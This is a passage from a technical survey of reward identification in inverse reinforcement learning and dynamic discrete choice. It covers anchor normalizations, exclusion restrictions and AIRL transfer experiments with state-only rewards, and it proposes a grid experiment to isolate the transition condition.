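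This works because the premise still restricts the reward, which may depend on whether the robot moved but not on which room it came from. With only two rooms, knowing that the robot just moved also reveals which room it came from, so the ambiguity returns. The state-only premise is therefore informative only if the state description leaves out some of the agent's history and the omitted part does not affect the reward.

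### A known payoff for one action

As mentioned earlier, economists often take the reward of one action in each state as known, which determines all the others. Let a* be this anchor action and g(s) its known reward. In Kang's proof of the result, which is due to Magnac and Thesmar, the policy equation for a* becomes

V(s) = g(s) − λ log π(a*|s) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a*) V(s').

This is the value equation of an agent that always takes the anchor action and receives g(s) − λ log π(a*|s) at each step. It has exactly one solution under any transition kernel because γ is below 1. Substituting V into the formula of Theorem 1 gives the reward for every other action. The method does not require linked states or deterministic transitions.

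Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020), in *Deep PQR*, implement these steps with neural networks, estimating the policy, then the Q values, then the reward. They prove that the method recovers the true reward when the policy and the transition kernel are known, and they bound the error when the kernel is unknown. They argue that assuming an anchor is more realistic in many settings than assuming a state-only reward and deterministic transitions. For example, a firm typically earns nothing from a product it doesn't sell or a market it doesn't enter. They illustrate the method with airlines' decisions to enter markets.

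An option to leave for good makes the calculation especially simple. If leaving pays nothing now or later, the equation reduces to V(s) = −λ log π(exit|s). Suppose a reader of a serial quits with probability 0.10 before the first chapter and 0.05 before the second. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the soft values are 2.30 and 3.00. The reward for reading the first chapter is then

log 0.90 + 2.30 − 0.9 × 3.00 ≈ −0.50.

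The chapter has a negative payoff, perhaps because of its price, but 90 percent of readers continue because they value the rest of the story.

According to Rawat and Rust, Lee and others used such an exit in 2026 to extend AIRL to action-dependent rewards for serialized fiction. Their version sets both the reward for leaving and the value of the absorbing state to zero. Neural networks use the chapters' text to estimate the reward for reading, and the model allows for unobserved differences between readers. Kang points out that adding an anchor to AIRL works this way when transitions are deterministic, because AIRL then recovers the log-probabilities needed for the calculation.

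The analyst must be able to find out the anchor action's payoff independently. This requirement suits firms that can stay out of a market and customers who can leave a service. It is less suitable for a robot that waits in a room, since the payoff for waiting is the reward of that room. If the reward is state-only, knowing one action's payoff in every state means knowing the whole reward.

### When the anchor's payoff is wrong

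Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalization rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which policies the model can fit. Any choice of g fits the data, so the observer cannot detect a wrong choice from the data. For the robot that loses 0.5 reward when it moves, the following table shows what happens if the observer wrongly sets the reward for "stay" to zero in both rooms.

| Room | Action | Probability | True reward | Reward with "stay" set to 0 |
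|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0.348 | 0 | 0 |
| A | move | 0.652 | −0.5 | 8.5 |
| B | stay | 0.836 | 1 | 0 |
| B | move | 0.164 | 0.5 | −9.5 |

The observer misjudged one reward by 1, which changed the rewards for moving by 9 and 10. Being in B forever is worth 10 more than being in A forever, and the false reward has to account for this difference in the rewards for changing rooms. Now suppose someone swaps the effects of the two buttons, but each button keeps its reward. A robot with the true reward then spends 64 percent of its time in B, while one with the false reward is almost never there, because it collects 8.5 at every step by staying in A.

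*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) gives a general criterion for such cases. A prediction is identified only if it is the same for all parameter values that are equivalent under the model. Otherwise, any definite answer comes from the normalization. Gao also warns that percentages depend on where the scale has its zero. Warming from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000 percent in Celsius but only 3.6 percent in Kelvin. Percentage comparisons of rewards are also meaningless as long as an additive constant is unknown.

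Some predictions can be made without an anchor. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that log π(a|s) can replace the reward when we compare the discounted rewards of two policies. We can also use log π(a|s) to predict how the agent will behave if some actions become unavailable. Both results require the original transition kernel and discount factor, because the shaping terms don't cancel otherwise.

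The same paper generalizes the anchor by letting the analyst fix the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy, instead of the reward for one action. The analyst can measure this average if an auxiliary data set contains actual payoffs for actions drawn from that policy. Without such data, analysts commonly make the rewards in each state sum to zero, but they have to justify this just as they would a zero payoff for one action.

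Setting a payoff to zero can introduce a further assumption, even when the zero is plausible. In a model of market entry, *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* sets the payoff of inactivity to zero whether or not the firm was active in the previous period. This also sets the cost of leaving the market to zero. An analyst predicting how severance rules affect closures should not start with that normalization.

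### Exclusion restrictions

An exclusion restriction assumes that some variable affects the agent's future but not its current payoff. Economists mainly use them to estimate the discount factor, usually after fixing the payoff of an anchor action. For example, drivers in a loyalty program collect points when they buy gasoline. If the points already collected do not affect the immediate payoff of a purchase, a rise in purchases as drivers approach a reward is evidence of how much they discount it.

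Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that one kind of exclusion restriction determines the discount factor. It compares taking some action now and the anchor action next with taking the anchor action twice, with optimal choices afterward in both cases. The restriction is that the first plan's advantage over the second is the same in two states. Abbring and Daljord object that this comparison already includes future payoffs, so it is hard to justify in practice. They instead equate two immediate payoffs, such as those of buying gasoline with few loyalty points and with many. This gives one equation for the discount factor, but the equation can have several solutions. In one of their numerical examples, both 0.34 and 0.95 solve it. If the restriction produces enough variation in future payoffs, the solution is unique in problems where the anchor action resets the state, such as engine replacement.

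The same idea can help to recover a reward when the discount factor is known. Any assumed equality between rewards becomes a linear equation for v once we substitute the formula of Theorem 1. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if n − 1 of these equations are independent. The state-only premise assumes n(k − 1) equalities, all between actions in the same state. In the two rooms, a single weaker assumption is enough, namely that moving costs the same in both directions. Subtracting the two log-odds of staying then gives

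0.9 × 2 [V(B) − V(A)] = 1.626 + 0.626,

so V(B) − V(A) ≈ 1.25. The formula of Theorem 1 gives the correct moving cost of 0.5 and the correct difference of 1 between the rooms. This assumption fits the robot better than a state-only reward does, but it uses the only available restriction, so the observer cannot test it with the same data.

Even when no exact equality is plausible, the analyst may know the direction of an effect, such as that a bus never becomes cheaper to run as its mileage rises. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) notes that restrictions on the shape of payoffs have long been used in static models of choice. Such an inequality generally narrows the range of possible rewards without selecting a single one.

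## Experiments with state-only rewards

Fu and colleagues presented the first tests of AIRL in 2018. They compared a version whose learned reward g depends only on the state with one whose g may also depend on the action. Their experiments range from small random environments with known transition probabilities to simulated robots.

### Random environments

The small environments had 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition matrices. The agent received a reward of 1 whenever it acted in state 0 and no reward elsewhere, and every run began in state 1. With so few states, the researchers could solve the soft Bellman equations iteratively, so the results do not depend on how well a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy.

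The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the state-action version learned a shaped advantage. The researchers then drew a new transition matrix and trained a new policy on each learned reward. The policy trained on the state-only reward did as well as one trained on the true reward, but the one trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

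As explained earlier, dense random matrices almost certainly meet the exact condition. But the AIRL theorem assumes deterministic transitions, so the algorithm did better here than the theory guarantees. The experiment includes no environment where the exact condition fails, so it cannot show whether that condition matters.

The econirl software package includes a later test of the same size. According to econirl's *AIRL*, the learner received 24,000 observations from an environment with 16 states, 4 actions and a state-only reward, and trained for 150 rounds. Its policy had a total variation distance of only 0.006 from the correct one, but its reward had a normalized error of about 10 percent. The learner was also given four features of the state whose weighted sum was the reward, so it had to find four weights instead of 16 separate rewards. Those weights can be recoverable even where the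 transitions alone would leave several state-only rewards possible.

econirl also reports a loss of only 0.0038 after a change in the transitions. This number does not show that the learned reward transfers, because it measures how the old policy performs, unchanged, in the new environment. If reusing the old policy costs so little, the new transitions probably required little new behavior.

### A shifted maze and a disabled ant

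Fu and colleagues also tested transfer in two continuous environments. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. It has to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, a four-legged robot called the ant learns to run forward, and the researchers then shrink and disable its two front legs.

The experiments compared AIRL with two other methods. GAN-GCL is also adversarial, but its discriminator judges whole trajectories instead of single steps. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) copies the demonstrator's policy without producing a reusable reward, so its score comes from running its old policy in the new environment. All methods used the same policy optimizer, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). Scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

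| Method | Learned reward | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | state-action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state-action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, old policy | none | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | not needed | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL closed 98 percent of the gap between reusing GAIL's policy and training on the true reward. With the ant, it closed about half. The disabled ant learned to turn until it faced forward and then crawl on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations.

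The most informative comparison is between the two versions of AIRL, since they differ only in whether the reward term g can depend on actions as well as states. This comparison supports the claim that a state-only reward transfers better. The GAN-GCL results show that restricting the reward to states is not enough by itself, but GAN-GCL had already done poorly in the original environments.

### The cost in plain imitation

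Restricting the reward to depend only on state can make a learner worse at copying the demonstrator when no transfer is needed. Fu and colleagues measured this on four standard tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task and, as before, five runs.

| Task | AIRL, state-action | AIRL, state-only | GAIL | Demonstrator | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −204.7 | −221.5 | −226.0 | −179.6 | −654.5 |
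| Ant | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1358.7 | 1537.9 | −108.1 |
| Swimmer | 139.1 | 136.4 | 140.2 | 141.1 | −11.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1642.8 | 1811.2 | −988.4 |

Using a state-only reward lowers the score slightly on three tasks, but on HalfCheetah the state-only version scores less than half as much as the state-action version. This may be because the standard HalfCheetah reward includes a penalty for large motor torques, which depends on the action.

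Later results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. In *f-IRL*, policies trained on state-only rewards earned 93 to 98 percent of the demonstrator's return on HalfCheetah, with 1 to 16 demonstrations. That demonstrator earned about 12,000, so a torque penalty would have been a much smaller part of its total. The paper's own version of AIRL, which used SAC instead of TRPO, reached only 19 percent on HalfCheetah and close to zero on three other robots, despite extensive tuning. How AIRL is implemented can therefore matter at least as much as restricting its reward to states.

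### Later transfer tests

*f-IRL* also repeats the ant transfer experiment. Its method scored 141.1, while maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a reward by maximum likelihood, scored 145.5 with a state-only reward. With up to 50 demonstrations, the best run of the f-IRL method reached 232.5.

We can't conclude from these numbers that either method is better than AIRL. The paper copies AIRL's 130.3 from Fu and colleagues, and its own AIRL run did not reach that score. The 232.5 comes from the best run, while the 130.3 is an average. (The paper also gives GAIL's score on the ant as −29.9, which is the original figure for the maze.) The new policies were trained with SAC, but the 315.5 benchmark for the true reward came from TRPO.

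In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues extended the test to five transfers, using three pairs of mazes, the disabled ant, and an ant with legs twice as long. They tried PPO and SAC both for learning the reward and for training the new policy, with five random seeds for each combination. Learning the reward with PPO and then training with SAC worked nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five cases. This combination also worked with rewards saved at several points late in training, so its success did not depend on exactly when training stopped. The rewards that AIRL learned with SAC transferred poorly.

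It is unclear what these results reveal about g, because the written procedure does not transfer g alone. It transfers AIRL's full training reward, f(s,s') − log π(a|s), where π is the policy from the old environment. In an ideal deterministic case, f equals log π on every old transition, so this reward is zero throughout the old environment. If an action now leads to a different state, its reward becomes

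γ [V(new next state) − V(old next state)],

where V is the old soft value.

In the example of the robot with two rooms, this reward makes the robot head for room B with probability 0.858 after someone swaps the effects of its buttons, compared with 0.711 under the true reward. If nobody changes the buttons, the robot presses them at random under this reward. A fully converged discriminator would therefore give the agent no reason to seek the goal in the unchanged parts of a maze. The good results probably mean that the discriminator had not fully converged, or that the code transferred something other than the written reward.

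The two papers by this group also explain SAC's poor results differently. *Rethinking* attributes them to SAC's entropy bonus. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang and colleagues, attributes them to the variance that arises when an algorithm learns from an older policy's actions and reweights them by how likely the current policy is to take them. Standard SAC reuses old data without these weights, so the variance calculation does not describe it. PPO and SAC differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Comparing SAC with and without the double entropy bonus would be a better test.

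### Do the benchmarks satisfy the condition?

As mentioned earlier, Fu and colleagues and *f-IRL* both claim that all their test environments are decomposable. Each makes this claim in a single sentence. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the MuJoCo or Atari environments are decomposable, and they add that many environments have random transitions anyway.

We can check the condition directly in the simplest environments. In one *f-IRL* task, the agent is a point in a square room, and each action moves it by a chosen amount along each axis. From any position, the agent can reach all nearby positions in one step, so chains of links connect the whole room and the condition holds.

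For a pendulum, whether the condition holds can depend on the order of two lines in the simulator's code. The condition fails, as it does for the point mass, if the simulator uses the torque to compute a new angular velocity, limits this velocity to a top speed, and then changes the angle by the new velocity times dt.

If the simulator instead updates the angle before applying the speed limit, the condition holds. Near top speed, different torques can then lead to different angles at the same limited velocity, which links states that would otherwise be in separate classes. However, the evidence comes only from choices made near top speed, which a demonstrator that keeps the pendulum balanced upright rarely makes.

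For the walking robots, the condition can hold only if the simulator departs from the simple update schemes discussed earlier. None of these papers shows that such departures link all states, so Gleave and Toyer's position is the best supported.

### What good or poor transfer can reveal

If the ant's simulator uses one of these simple schemes, disabling two legs hides the same kind of error as making the point mass heavier. The same is true of a maze in which the agent pushes the point by force, because a wall acts on the point's velocity. In these cases, the test cannot detect the errors that decomposability would rule out.

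A learned reward can thus transfer well even if it is wrong by much more than a constant. Good transfer shows only that the remaining errors do little harm in one new environment. The inputs to the reward may also prevent some errors. In the standard version of the ant, for example, the agent does not observe its horizontal position, so a learned reward cannot confuse forward speed with forward position, whether or not the transitions help rule out that error.

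Poor transfer is just as hard to interpret. On the disabled ant, a policy trained on the reward from state-only AIRL scored 185 points less than one trained on the true reward. The transitions may have left the reward ambiguous, the adversarial training may have stopped short of its optimum, or the demonstrations may have missed states that the disabled ant visits. If the true reward includes a penalty for using the motors, no state-only reward can equal it. The f-IRL method's higher score with more demonstrations suggests that the amount of data affects transfer, but that score comes from the best run, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

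### An experiment that isolates the transition condition

A decisive experiment would change the links between states and keep everything else as similar as possible. A deterministic 10-by-10 grid would be suitable, with opposite edges joined so that an agent leaving on the right comes back on the left. The four actions move the agent up, down, left and right. As on the earlier checkerboard, the cells form two linked classes, one for each color. To create a decomposable version, we replace "up" with "stay" in a single cell. This changes only one of the 400 transitions but links all the cells.

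The experiment would use two true rewards. Both start from the same random number for each cell, but the first adds 1 to every white cell and the second adds 1 to every black cell. In the original grid, a soft-optimal demonstrator behaves identically under both, so no learning method can recover both. In the version with a "stay" cell, its behavior differs, and a good method should recover both. Using two rewards also guards against an algorithm matching a single reward by chance. An algorithm biased toward small rewards might always choose the same difference between the colors, so its results would agree across random seeds without being correct.

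The experiment would test each learned reward in two new environments. In one, the agent has an additional "stay" action in every cell, so an error in the reward difference between the colors can change its behavior. In the other, the four original actions swap effects but every move still changes the color, so the same error should be harmless. A failure there would suggest some other problem.

To separate the transition condition from other causes, the researchers would run four learners in order:

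| Learner | Source of error it adds |
|---|---|
| Solve the equations with the exact policy | None beyond ambiguity in the reward |
| Solve them with a policy estimated from counts | Limited data |
| Run AIRL with tables and exact policy updates | Adversarial training |
| Run AIRL with neural networks and PPO or SAC | Approximation and policy optimization |

The first learner should recover the reward differences within each color in both grids, but it should recover the difference between the colors only in the grid with a "stay" cell. If a later learner fails in that grid as well, the table shows where the new error arises. Repeating the experiment with a small penalty for moving would show how much an action-dependent reward harms recovery.

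The number of "stay" cells should also vary, because one cell provides little evidence. Suppose that γ is 0.9, λ is 1, and the agent visits all cells and takes all four actions about equally often. Estimating the reward difference between the colors with a standard error of 0.1 then requires about 2,400 visits to the "stay" cell, or 240,000 steps. If every cell has a "stay" action, roughly 2,400 steps are enough. With 24,000 steps, the size of econirl's data set, a single "stay" cell would give a standard error of about 0.3. Varying the number of "stay" cells could show how the error shrinks as they become more common, as well as whether the condition holds.

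Researchers could then repeat the comparison in continuous space, using a point that the agent moves directly and a mass that it pushes by force. The new environment would have to change how position follows from velocity, as the circular track does, because the error would not show if only the mass or the friction changed.
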